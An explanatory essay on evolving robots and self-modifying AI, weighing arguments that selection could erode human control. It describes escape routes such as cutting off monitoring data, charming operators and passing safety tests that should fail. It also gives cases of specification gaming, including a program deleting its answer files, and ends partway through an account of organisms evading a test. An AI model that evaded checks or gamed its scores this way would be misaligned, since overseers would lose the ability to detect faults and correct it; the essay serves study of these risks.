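# Robots that evolve: the risk of losing human control, and whether evolved designs can be understood and overseen

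## What it means for a robot to evolve, and where people stand in the process

Engineers can let a computer breed robots instead of designing them by hand. The computer varies a population of designs at random, tests each one, drops the worst and varies the rest again. Some researchers fear that robots bred this way, or machines that modify themselves, could escape human control. Others answer that people choose what the tests reward and control what reproduces, as farmers have done with livestock for thousands of years.

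Evolutionary robotics is the design of robot controllers, bodies or both by repeated variation and selection. A controller is the program or network that turns a robot's sensor readings into actions. Most of the work has taken place in computer simulation, as *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) points out, and *Seven Sources of Physical AI Capability Formation* (2026) still locates the physical evidence mainly in experimental systems. One exception is the first version of Sony's AIBO robot dog, which walked with an evolved gait, according to *Evolutionary Robotics* (Silva, Correia and Christensen, 2016). But the fear of losing human control is mostly about where the technique could lead.

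The idea is also far older than the field. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*. Butler argued that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants, and he expected machines to become dominant. The obstacle he saw was that machines needed people to make more machines. He wrote that this "will remain always in our hands", but a few lines later he conceded that people might well give machines reproductive organs, since doing so would be in their own interest. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the origin of the word "robot", a human advises the last robots to "breed like animals". *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) recounts Alan Turing's proposal in the 1950s that mutation and selective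 reproduction could produce intelligent machines too difficult for a person to design. Experiments on autonomous robots began only in the early 1990s, and Silva and colleagues credit groups in California, Lausanne, Sussex and Italy. The Californian group generated controllers for a six-legged robot on a workstation, and a person watched and scored every trial.

### One generation, step by step

Evolution works on a genotype, the heritable specification for building a robot. The built robot and its behaviour are the phenotype. The fitness function gives each design a score, which determines whether it reproduces. *Evolutionary Robotics* (Doncieux, Bredeche and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual cycle: translate each genotype into a robot or a part of one, put it in its environment, watch what it does for a while, compute its fitness, pick parents by fitness, and make the next generation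 by randomly changing the parents' genotypes.

An invented example shows how little machinery this needs. Take a robot with two wheels and two distance sensors, one on each side. A sensor reads 0 when nothing is near and 1 when an obstacle almost touches it. Call the left reading L and the right reading R, and let the controller set the wheel speeds like this:

left wheel = 0.5 + a·L + c·R

right wheel = 0.5 + b·L + d·R

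The genotype is the four numbers (a, b, c, d). Construction here means copying them into the controller; if the body evolved, it would mean printing and assembling parts. The computer draws four genotypes at random, and each robot gets one minute in a walled arena. The fitness function is metres travelled minus the number of collisions.

| Robot | Genotype (a, b, c, d) | Behaviour | Metres | Collisions | Score |
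|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, −0.5, 0.1, 0.1) | turns away from walls on its left, drives straight on past those on its right | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| B | (0.1, 0.1, −0.4, 0.7) | turns away from walls on its right, drives straight on past those on its left | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| C | (−0.5, 0.6, 0.3, −0.4) | turns towards a wall on either side | 4 | 9 | −5 |
| D | (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | stops short of the first wall | 1 | 0 | 1 |

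Selection makes A and B the parents. Recombination then mixes their genotypes to make two children. One child gets its first two numbers from A and its last two from B. Its genotype, (0.6, −0.5, −0.4, 0.7), produces a robot that turns away from walls on both sides. The other child gets the remaining numbers, (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), and never turns. Mutation then adds a small random change, for example changing −0.4 to −0.3 in the first child. The two children replace C and D, and the next round begins.

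The computer only compared four scores, so nobody had to know which number does what. Judging a design by its observed behaviour, without knowing how it works inside, is called phenotypic evaluation. One hazard of this method is that a design can score well on the stated criterion in a way its author did not intend, which researchers call specification gaming. If the experimenter had asked only for few collisions, Robot D would have won with a perfect record by barely moving.

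Floreano and Keller describe the real experiment behind this toy example. Their two-wheeled robot had eight distance sensors, and its genotype encoded the strength of the connections from sensors to wheels. They ran three separate populations of 80, and in fewer than 100 generations most of the robots drove round a looping maze without collisions. Methods vary a good deal. *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development* used no recombination. Each of 20 genotypes produced one copy of itself, with a 2 per cent chance of flipping each bit, and the copy survived only if it outscored the worst parent. Some researchers use novelty search, which drops the task from the score and rewards a robot for behaving unlike its predecessors. This can get a robot through a maze where heading straight for the goal leads to a dead end.

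### Who decides what reproduces

People use the phrase "evolving robots" for at least five arrangements, and the human role differs between them. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, variants reproduce and compete without people deciding which survive. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the paper overstates how near the danger is, but in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) he accepts much the same distinction and argues that everything depends on the selection pressures and who controls reproduction. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) objects that regulators cannot use the distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. This is a reasonable objection, since some real systems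 fall between the two scenarios.

In the most common arrangement, which is also the easiest to control, evolution runs in simulation, engineers copy the winning controller to a robot, and the controller then stays fixed. *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* (Sofge, Potter and colleagues, 2007) describes a learning system called SAMUEL that evolved sets of rules for tracking, navigation and obstacle avoidance in this way, with only the best set tested on hardware. The experimenter writes the fitness function, can stop the run at any generation and can decide not to upload the result. Simulation is faster than evolving on a real robot, and safer, because a real robot running a bad early controller might wreck itself or injure a bystander. The drawback is the reality gap, the difference between how a design performs in simulation and on a physical robot.

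Evolving the body together with the controller adds a checkpoint, because someone or something has to build the result. In the best-known case, from 2000, Lipson and Pollack evolved simulated bodies made of bars, joints and actuators, along with the networks that drove them, selecting for distance covered on a flat surface. A machine then printed the winning bodies in plastic, and a human assistant fitted the motors. Automated fabricators are starting to take over that job. The fitness function still determines what reproduces, but the score becomes harder to interpret. In *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential* (2025), each mutation changes either the body or the controller, so a new body starts out with a controller that evolved for an old one, and a good body can fail for that reason alone. *Generational Replacement and Learning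 for High-Performing and Diverse Populations in Evolvable Robots* (2026) describes the usual remedy, in which an outer loop evolves bodies while an inner loop lets each new robot learn to control its own body.

People have a smaller role when the evolving population consists of robots already at work. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2017) reviews collectives in which every robot runs its own copy of the evolutionary program. The program continually scores the robot's performance, sends its genotype to other robots within range and stores the genotypes it receives. When triggered, for example by a time limit or low energy, the program uses the stored genotypes to make a new controller, which replaces the robot's current one. No person or central computer picks the parents, and the process continues after deployment. Designers write the rules for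 exchange and replacement, but whether two robots meet to exchange genotypes depends largely on how they move, which is also evolving. Even where designers set no task score, genotypes that spread well have an advantage.

A person can switch such robots off or recall them, but evolution proceeds without human approval at any step. This is close to an ecosystem scenario, but much more limited because only controllers reproduce and the number of bodies stays the same. Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk (2012), in *Embodied artificial evolution*, call these systems weakly embodied and reserve "strongly embodied" for systems in which the physical objects themselves are born and die. For strongly embodied systems, they want both a kill switch that shuts the whole system down and a separate freeze switch that stops further evolution but leaves the existing machines running.

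Learning after deployment differs from evolution because one robot changes during its own lifetime and nothing reproduces. Silva and colleagues describe an algorithm by Cully and colleagues that helps robots cope with damage. Evolution in simulation first produces a map of many different behaviours that perform well. If the deployed robot's performance falls below a threshold set by the user, perhaps because a leg has broken, the robot tries promising behaviours from the map until one works. People can examine the map beforehand and choose the threshold, but they do not approve the behaviour that the robot settles on. Learning becomes part of evolution only when successors inherit what a robot has learned. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls this inheritance Lamarckian and reserves "Darwinian" for selection among variants that already exist.

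The last case is programs that rewrite themselves. They belong to the wider class of self-modifying systems, machines that change their own program or body in use, whether or not they reproduce. Each version of the program is the parent of the next, so whoever accepts an update decides what reproduces. An accepted change can persist and shape later changes, which is the reason *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) gives for putting controls at this step. The methods it reviews restrict which changes the program may try, control which ones it keeps, or adapt the defences as attacks evolve. A person can reject an update if it waits for approval, or restore the previous version if somebody has kept it. If the program runs its own acceptance test, people influence which updates it accepts only through the design of that test.

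### Designing the process instead of the robot

In ordinary, or first-order, engineering, people develop a robot directly. Eiben and colleagues use the term second-order engineering for building a process that designs the machines. Second-order engineers who worry about a robot's behaviour have to set a rule for the process, such as a limit on where robots may reproduce or a safety test for every new one, rather than change the robot itself. In their 2021 paper, Eiben and colleagues expect people's influence on the end product to weaken, because variation is random and selection favours whatever works at the task. They see a resulting risk that robots will multiply unchecked, do harm while carrying out their task, or come to dominate.

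How much influence people lose is debatable. In the four-number example, the experimenter never chose 0.6 or −0.5, but did choose the sensors, the formula, the size of the mutations, the arena and the score. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes the field as one "in which we hand-design the replicator". Eiben and colleagues grant that people design the robots' genetic code and the mutation and recombination operators, and that a person could examine a new genotype and destroy it before any robot is built from it. So in most of today's second-order engineering, people give up authorship of the design but keep a say in its reproduction. In embodied evolution, they deliberately give up much of both.

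### Understanding a machine and being able to stop it

Interpretability and overseeability should be treated as separate demands on evolved robots, though they are often combined. A design is interpretable if a person can explain how it produces its behaviour and predict that behaviour in new cases. It is overseeable if people can monitor, test, correct and stop the machine or the process that makes it.

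People may be able to stop a machine that nobody understands. The maze robots that Floreano and Keller describe settled at about half their top speed, and another 100 generations did not make them faster. Extra experiments showed that the sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds, too slowly to detect a wall in time at higher speed. Before those experiments, nobody could explain the speed, but anyone could have stopped the robot by picking it up. Conversely, an engineer might understand every line of the rule a swarm uses to exchange controllers but have no way to reach the swarm once it is working in a deep mine.

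Still, a stop button helps only if the person holding it knows when to press it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even breeding under full human control can go wrong for this reason. As evolvable systems grow more complex, they argue, evaluation will inevitably be phenotypic, meaning based on how a system behaves, and this limits how well anyone can test for rare catastrophic failures. Their subject is evolvable AI in general, but the four-number robot shows the same problem on a small scale. The promising child, (0.6, −0.5, −0.3, 0.7), turns away from a wall on either side. When it faces a wall squarely, however, both sensors read 1, and the formula gives 0.8 for the left wheel and 0.7 for the right, compared with 0.5 on open floor. The robot speeds up into the wall and hardly turns. Neither parent has this fault. A trial would miss it if the robot happened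 to meet every wall at an angle, but a person who can read the four numbers can find it by simple addition.

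## The theoretical case that selection erodes human control, and the case against it

When farmers spray a field, the insects that tolerate the poison survive, and their offspring inherit the tolerance. The theoretical argument that people could lose control of evolving robots uses the same reasoning. If robots that evade control slightly better leave more successors as a result, each generation will be a little harder to control than the last. Critics accept this reasoning for insects but doubt that it applies to machines whose breeding people supervise.

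### Three risks from evolving robots

Eiben and colleagues (2021) imagine a population of robots that reproduce without human help and change at random from one generation to the next. They derive three risks from this scenario.

The multiplication risk is that the robots breed so fast that they use up space, energy or raw materials. The paper compares this to a locust plague, in which no single insect does much harm but the swarm strips a region of its crops. When the paper appeared, no 3D printer could make a complete robot with its processor, battery, sensors and motors, so robots could multiply only while somebody kept supplying ready-made components. The paper predicted that this limit would be temporary.

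The maladaptation risk comes from the fitness function. Selection rewards only success at the task, so robots might take houses apart for the stones or cut up car tyres for the rubber. In the worst case, they might hurt people who got in their way. This is specification gaming by physical robots, and it can happen even if people never lose control of reproduction. If the test arena contains no houses, a breeder who picks every parent by hand can still pick a robot that would destroy them. The breeder can penalise damage in the fitness function, but only the kinds of damage that somebody has thought of.

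The domination risk is that robots become better than people at thinking, physical work or staying calm, and that people let them arrange more and more of life. Eiben and colleagues compare this to a parent who restricts where a child can go. People would lose some of their autonomy even if nobody got hurt. Evolution seems to matter least here, since people could also defer to an excellent robot that engineers had designed by hand.

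The paper also claims that robots with the intelligence of animals could do significant harm, because they have bodies and could cooperate as ants and wasps do. This makes the scenario easier to believe than a takeover by a superintelligent computer. But limited intelligence is less of an obstacle to doing harm than to escaping control. Locusts are hard to control because they breed out of people's reach, not because they outwit people. Robots of similar intelligence would also have to breed out of reach to escape control.

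### Three escape routes

Eiben and colleagues propose several safeguards, including a central facility as the only place where robots can reproduce. They also describe three ways a changing population could get round these safeguards.

People could lose control for technical reasons. Robots might find a way to reproduce outside the facility, which the paper describes as very unlikely, or stop sending the data that people use to monitor them, which it describes as more realistic. People could also lose control if the robots lose their built-in values. Designers could give the first robots no inclination to reproduce independently, but mutation can alter that trait like any other, so somebody would have to check that each new robot still lacks that inclination.

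The third route is human affection. People grow fond of robots, and features such as big eyes, appealing sounds or a certain way of moving could encourage this. If a fond operator gives such a robot extra energy, lets it reproduce or hesitates over the kill switch, those features will spread. This can happen without any robot leaving the facility or understanding what a kill switch is. Eiben and colleagues cite no experiment in which this happened to an evolving population, so the size of the effect is unknown. However, researchers could use ordinary robots to measure how often an appealing design makes people hesitate to shut a robot down.

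Fumiya Iida was far less worried in the World Economic Forum's *Is it dangerous to have robots evolving by themselves?* (2015). His group at Cambridge had built a "mother" robot that assembled and tested small crawling robots. Iida argued that engineers build technology piece by piece, through understanding why and how things work, so evolving robots "will always be" within expected boundaries and control.

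This was clearly true of his own robots, which consisted of one to five plastic cubes with a small motor inside and could not build anything. The word "always" is harder to defend, because Iida wrote in the same article that some of the designs had surprised his team and that he saw no reason why later robots could not become mothers themselves. An engineer may understand every cube and motor but still be unable to predict what designs selection will produce from them after a thousand generations.

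### The general argument from natural selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes the argument for AI systems in general, with or without bodies. It has two premises:

1. Competition between companies and between states may weaken safety measures so much that natural selection becomes a dominant force in deciding which AI systems spread.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

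He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own information, often at the expense of others. Selfishness in this sense does not require intention. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, has no intentions, but it makes an ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat the ant and become the fluke's next host.

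Hendrycks argues that natural selection applies to machines, using three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems plausibly meet all three, because firms want different systems for different jobs, developers reuse code and data from earlier versions, and some products sell better than others.

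He then asks the reader to imagine two AI systems, one that is easy to turn off and another so embedded in daily operations that turning it off would disrupt them. Owners will turn off the first far more often. After enough rounds of this, most of the surviving systems are hard to turn off, although no person or machine intended that.

Hendrycks also points to the history of AI. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems learned for themselves and performed better, but people understood them less well. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) counts an AI as selfish if it helps people develop more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to interpret, because this reduces human control. The history is good evidence that people will give up understanding for performance, but much weaker evidence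 that machines are becoming evasive, since engineers chose the new methods for their results. Hendrycks acknowledges that unprecedented global coordination could thwart natural selection.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish breeding from natural selection more carefully in *Evolvable AI*. Their abstract places the main danger in the ecosystem scenario, where they expect cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation to arise even in very simple systems. They also see two dangers in attempts to keep control, both described in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. First, any imperfect control of reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help a machine escape it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Second, developers will breed AI for cognitive ability, which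 makes a machine harder to control. High intelligence is not essential to the argument, since the rabies virus has none and still manipulates the mammals it infects.

### The argument in numbers

A small calculation shows how much depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose one machine in a million carries a heritable trait that helps it evade control, and call such machines evaders. For every 1.0 successors that a controlled machine leaves, an evader leaves r. The odds of evaders to controlled machines are then multiplied by r in each generation:

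odds after n generations = starting odds × rⁿ

With r = 1.1, the odds reach one to one when 1.1ⁿ equals a million. That gives n = ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.1), or about 145 generations.

| Successors per evader (r) | Generations from one in a million to even odds |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | never, the odds shrink |
| 1.00 | never, the odds stay the same |
| 1.01 | about 1,390 |
| 1.10 | about 145 |
| 1.50 | about 34 |
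| 2.00 | about 20 |

The change is hard to notice at first. With r = 1.1, evaders still make up only 1.4 per cent of the population after 100 generations, and an inspector who examined 50 random machines would have an even chance of finding no evaders. By generation 145 they are half the population, and 48 generations later they are 99 per cent. If building and testing a generation of robots takes a week, 145 generations take almost three years. Hendrycks imagines AI systems modifying themselves up to thousands of times an hour, and at a thousand an hour, 145 generations would take about nine minutes.

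If robots cannot reproduce outside a controlled facility, and evasion brings no benefit inside it, then r = 1 and the evaders stay at one in a million. If evaders wander off and leave no successors, r falls below 1. But confinement alone does not guarantee r = 1, because a robot can gain an advantage inside the facility by passing a safety test it should fail or by charming the operator.

The calculation isolates four premises:

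1. Machines differ, or will come to differ, in how well they evade control.
2. Their successors inherit the difference.
3. Evaders leave more successors, even after people have done what they can about it.
4. The advantage lasts for enough generations.

All four premises are empirical and each can fail by itself; only the arithmetic that connects them is certain. For instance, if mutation removes the trait from one in ten of the evaders' successors, the effective value of r drops from 1.1 to 0.99 and evasion slowly disappears. Chance also matters while evaders are rare. If the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.1, the descendants of a single evader will die out about four times in five.

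Rana and Singh list five properties that an assessor could check in a real system: whether it can create new instances of itself, whether changes persist in successors, what produces variation, which pressures determine what survives, and what access the system has to the outside world. The answers for a simulated robot on an isolated computer will differ a lot from those for a robot with access to a factory.

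The same formula covers the claim about imperfect control, which concerns the third premise. Suppose people try to destroy a population of escaped robots, and each sweep finds 90 per cent of the ordinary robots but only 80 per cent of the evaders. An evader is then twice as likely to survive, so r = 2, and evaders reach even odds after 20 sweeps if both kinds otherwise reproduce equally well. If the searchers improve and find 99 per cent of the ordinary robots, but still only 80 per cent of the evaders, then r = 20 and evaders outnumber the rest after five sweeps. Stricter control has therefore strengthened the selection for evasion. However, evaders can become the majority while the whole population dies out, if they reproduce too slowly. Only one evader in five survives a sweep, so each survivor has to become five robots before the next sweep to keep their numbers steady.

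Sources disagree on whether the argument requires reproduction. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* maintains that computers cannot evolve into humanity's successors unless they learn to replicate without human intervention. Hendrycks's argument requires only that later versions resemble earlier ones. He cites the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* goes further, using simulations to argue that a population can undergo Darwinian evolution even if its members never reproduce.

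For robots, both sides are partly right. A fleet of 1,000 robots that cannot reproduce might include ten that are hard to find. If the owner recalls half of the remaining ordinary robots every year and never catches those ten, then after seven years only about eight ordinary robots are left. The ten are now a majority of the fleet, but their number has not grown. A ban on reproduction therefore limits the number of uncontrolled machines, but it does not prevent the fleet as a whole from becoming less controllable.

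### The reply from domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich grant that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions, but object that dogs meet them too. People have bred many dogs for low aggression and obedience, and a dog that attacks people is likely to be killed or kept from breeding. They argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include dog breeding, then draws conclusions that follow only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses the survivors. In terms of the calculation, they think breeders will keep r below 1. If evaders leave 0.95 successors for every 1.0 that others leave, their odds fall from one in a million to about one in 1.7 billion over the same 145 generations.

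They support this with a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In his "Darwinian spaces", a population can be a clearer or more marginal case of evolution along several dimensions, including how faithfully traits are copied, whether small changes have small effects on success, and how far success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck. Boudry and Friederich add direction by intelligent agents, which they consider the most important dimension for AI. They expect engineers to redesign AI systems in large, deliberate leaps and to borrow ideas freely from competitors, both of which make the process less Darwinian.

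Evolved robots fit this picture only in part. They usually vary randomly and in small steps, and each typically inherits from one or two parents, so in these respects they are closer to animals than to commercial software. But selection usually follows a score that a person wrote. Boudry and Friederich think the direction of selection matters more than the direction of variation, so their reply still applies to the ordinary laboratory experiment. It applies much less to embodied evolution, where no person picks the parents.

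Critics of the claim that selection erodes human control also argue that natural selection "loses traction" when innovations spread across lineages. This is a weaker argument. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* points out that bacteria spread antibiotic resistance this way, by copying genes from quite different bacteria. Borrowing between lineages can therefore help a dangerous trait spread faster, even if it may make the family tree messier.

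Competition might still force breeders to accept dangerous machines. Boudry and Friederich respond by pointing to the history of aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safety, regulators demand it and an accident can ruin a company. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has so many uses that regulators may struggle to list the ways it can fail, and that engineers understand AI systems less well than they understand reactors. A further problem is that people can select for safety only as well as they can observe it. Passengers and regulators can count plane crashes, but a machine that avoids detection is hard to observe.

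Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated robots can be dangerous, since an army could breed robots for lethality while fully controlling their reproduction. They also accept Hendrycks's conclusion for machines that "go feral", meaning that they reproduce without human supervision and compete to survive. They quote a thought experiment by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos in which millions of robots in a walled jungle fight over a factory, and the winners use it to make more of themselves. Boudry and Friederich would expect the robots, after many generations, to strive to dominate and resist being switched off. They cannot rule out that somebody will build such a place, or that machines will go feral by accident.

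Domesticated animals can go feral, and *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that domestication is not always a one-way process. But escape is much easier for a horse, which needs grass and another horse to survive and reproduce, than for a robot, which needs motors, processors, batteries and something to assemble them. Software needs only a computer to run on, so it could more plausibly go feral than a robot body.

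### Does breeding for intelligence weaken control?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. Farmers bred cows for milk and maize for size, and neither trait made the organism harder to control. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes their argument that selecting AI for cognitive capacity is different because it closes "the very gap that enables human control".

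Boudry replies that people have improved chess computers for decades, and that programs far stronger than any grandmaster are no harder to control than weak ones. In his view, a drive for self-preservation or dominance has to come from either a programmer or thousands of generations of blind selection. This is a fair objection to the idea that intelligence automatically brings ambition. But a chess program deals only with the board, and knowing about its operators doesn't help it win. A robot that works among people might get a better score by predicting when its supervisor is looking, which would also make it better at evading control. Whether this happens probably depends on the task and how it is scored, so we can't infer the answer from chess programs.

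The two sides also disagree about who counts as a breeder. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that nobody controls copying centrally once developers publish a model for anyone to download. Users, hobbyists and competitors then all select for different things, which they think resembles ecology more than husbandry. Boudry answers that medieval crops and dog breeds also came from thousands of uncoordinated breeders. He says such breeders may want harmful things, but the harm then comes from human intentions and not from blind evolution. This distinction matters for assigning blame, but it offers less reassurance about safety, because a malicious breeder could still select robots for evading capture.

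Boudry largely agrees with his opponents that control would be imperfect. He thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or through malice, and that attempts to wipe them out would select for machines that are harder to wipe out. But he disputes how large the disaster would be, because computer viruses and the people who fight them have been adapting to each other for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. This is a reasonable argument that humans would not go extinct, but a weaker argument that they would keep control, since people in an endless arms race never get rid of the machines.

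### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed these arguments into a commentary for *PNAS*, which had published *Evolvable AI*, and its authors replied in July 2026. Both sides oppose letting machines evolve uncontrolled, but they disagree about how close that danger is and how much risk remains while people control the breeding.

Müller and colleagues argue that the danger is close, citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves. They concede that this copying did not result from evolution, but say it makes it possible to move to the ecosystem scenario. They also stand by their warning that even in a breeder scenario, phenotypic evaluation can miss rare catastrophic failures.

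Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that evaluation will probably be based on observable traits and that this carries some risk. But he points out that all breeding worked this way until recently. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing how genes work, and they kept control of them.

Dog breeding shows that breeders can control reproduction without understanding what they breed, but not that what they breed will be safe. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. Testing can easily miss rare faults in robots, since a design that fails catastrophically in one trial out of 10,000 has a 90 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 trials without a failure. How often evolved robots have such faults is an empirical question, and dog breeding provides little evidence about it.

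The dispute over deception involves a similar point. Müller and colleagues warn that deception gives machines leverage over people, whether it evolved or emerged in training. Boudry replies that a language model only imitates the deceptive people in its training data. A moth leaves more offspring if its misleading wing pattern works, but in his view a deployed model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone.

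Whatever its merits for language models, this gives little protection against evolved robots. Their reproduction depends on a score, and if behaviour that misleads the evaluator raises the score, the robot is in the same position as the moth. Boudry and Friederich have a better answer for this case, which is that deception would have to build up over many generations without breeders noticing and selecting against it. They know of no compelling reason to expect that. This answer, too, depends on how good the breeders' tests are.

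The last disagreement is about what to do under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because some experts think that AI could bring about the collapse of human society, they conclude that the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. This goes well beyond the declaration, which does not call for planning for the worst case.

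Boudry objects that the principle counts the dangers of a technology but ignores the harm of going without it. He blames it for avoidable deaths from air pollution where fear of radiation held back nuclear power, and for blindness in children who could have eaten Golden Rice, a crop modified to supply vitamin A. He allows that some catastrophes may be bad enough to justify a special rule, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the practical disagreement is small. Experiments on robots can test the four premises, but they can't settle how to weigh a small chance of disaster against lost benefits, which is a question of values.

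### Control and novelty

People use evolution partly because it finds designs they would not have thought of, and such designs are by nature hard to predict. The conflict between novelty and control is greatest in open-ended search, which keeps generating new kinds of design instead of working towards a fixed goal. Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman argued in 2020 that open-ended search gives up some control to gain novelty. Experimenters would have little reason to run such a search if they could predict its results, and restricting it to designs they already understand may exclude the ones they hope to find.

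The later debate over the Darwin Gödel Machine is partly about how much control people give up. This program keeps an archive of coding agents, uses a language model to write a new version of one of them, and tests the result on programming tasks. Some of the changes improve the system's own ability to write code. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see it as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry disagrees, because people chose the programming tasks, and success on those tasks largely determines which agents the program makes new versions of.

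He seems right that this is still breeding. But choosing the tasks gives people much more control over what the agents achieve than over how they achieve it. An experimenter who uses novelty search, which doesn't score agents on a task, has even less control. Still, people mainly give up the ability to predict the results in exchange for novelty, and they can keep the ability to stop the process.

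Human control may be harder to maintain outside the laboratory. Eiben and colleagues expect evolving robots to be useful on seafloors, in ultra-deep mines and on other planets, where they could adapt to the job without direct human oversight. They would be useful partly because no people would have to be there, but inspecting each new design or stopping the process in such places would be slow, expensive or impossible.

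## Surprises collected from evolution in simulation

A breeder can reject only the faults that somebody notices. For decades, researchers who ran evolution on computers told each other stories about designs that scored well but turned out to be doing something absurd. They rarely published these stories because they usually fixed the problem before writing the paper. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected 32 of them and was published in a journal in 2020.

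The organisers sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and picked what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The people behind each chosen story became co-authors. The paper describes itself as fact-checked, which mostly means that the original experimenters vouch for their own stories, often supported by an earlier publication or a video. In the paper, an outcome counts as surprising if it differs significantly from what the experimenter expected.

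Two of the paper's four categories cover surprises that were not faults: valid solutions that went beyond what the experimenters expected, and resemblances to living things. For example, one team searched for different gaits for a six-legged robot and assumed that none could keep all six feet off the ground. The simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

### Scores that miss the point

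In 1994 Karl Sims simulated a world with gravity and friction, and in it he evolved creatures made of connected blocks, with simple neural networks driving their joints. He hoped they would evolve limbs or snake-like movements. His fitness function was a creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures that evolved were tall and rigid, and they moved by falling over. Some added a somersault to get further.

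A rough calculation shows why falling over earned a good score for speed. If a rigid pole 10 metres high topples without its foot slipping, its centre moves 5 metres sideways, which averages half a metre per second over ten seconds. A pole twice as high scores twice as much. Growing taller takes only bigger blocks, whereas crawling takes several joints moving in the right order. Anyone who watches the creatures can see the trick, but the score alone looks like progress. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

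Closing one loophole can open another. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump, and first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some jumped about 7 centimetres, but others scored well by being tall and standing still. He then scored how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground, and some creatures did almost ten times better. When he watched them, he saw that they had a heavy head on a long thin pole. Instead of jumping, they kicked off, fell head first and swung their foot into the air.

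In a third case, the evolving programs had access to the files used to score them. GenProg evolves repairs for faulty software. In one experiment, it scored each program by how closely its output matched the correct answers, which were stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores, but the researchers inspected them by hand and found that they were still broken. One program had deleted the answer files, and with nothing left to compare against, the test gave every program a perfect score.

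### Flaws in the simulator

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums to bring the aircraft to a quick, smooth stop. The score favoured low stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

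That made him suspicious. He found no bug in the evolutionary program, so he checked the physics simulator and found the fault in how the computer stored the braking force. A number too large for its storage space rolled over to zero, like an old car's odometer after 99,999. The simulator therefore treated an enormous force as zero, and software that would probably have wrecked a real aircraft earned a perfect score.

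Nick Cheney and his colleagues had similar trouble with soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator took larger time steps when a body had fewer cells. Bodies with few cells evolved, and these could sink into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed them back out, which sent them vibrating across the floor. The team raised the minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed the rule for time steps.

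A design that depends on a simulator bug should fail when somebody builds it, because the bug doesn't exist in the physical world. Such failures contribute to the reality gap, the difference between how a design performs in simulation and in reality. They also offer some protection, but only against tricks that need the simulator. Evolved circuits have exploited physical quirks of their own hardware, and a real robot can fall over instead of walking, just as a simulated one can.

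### A test that the organisms could recognise

Charles Ofria's experiment comes closest to the feared outcome of machines evolving to evade control. His organisms were small programs that copied themselves inside a computer. Those that performed certain computing tasks ran faster and so copied faster. To study how populations cope with high mutation rates, Ofria had to stop mutations from improving copying speed.

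He set the system to pause whenever a mutation occurred, move the mutant to an isolated test environment and measure how fast it copied itself. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system destroyed it. Copying speed in the population should therefore never have risen, but after staying constant for a while, it began to climb.

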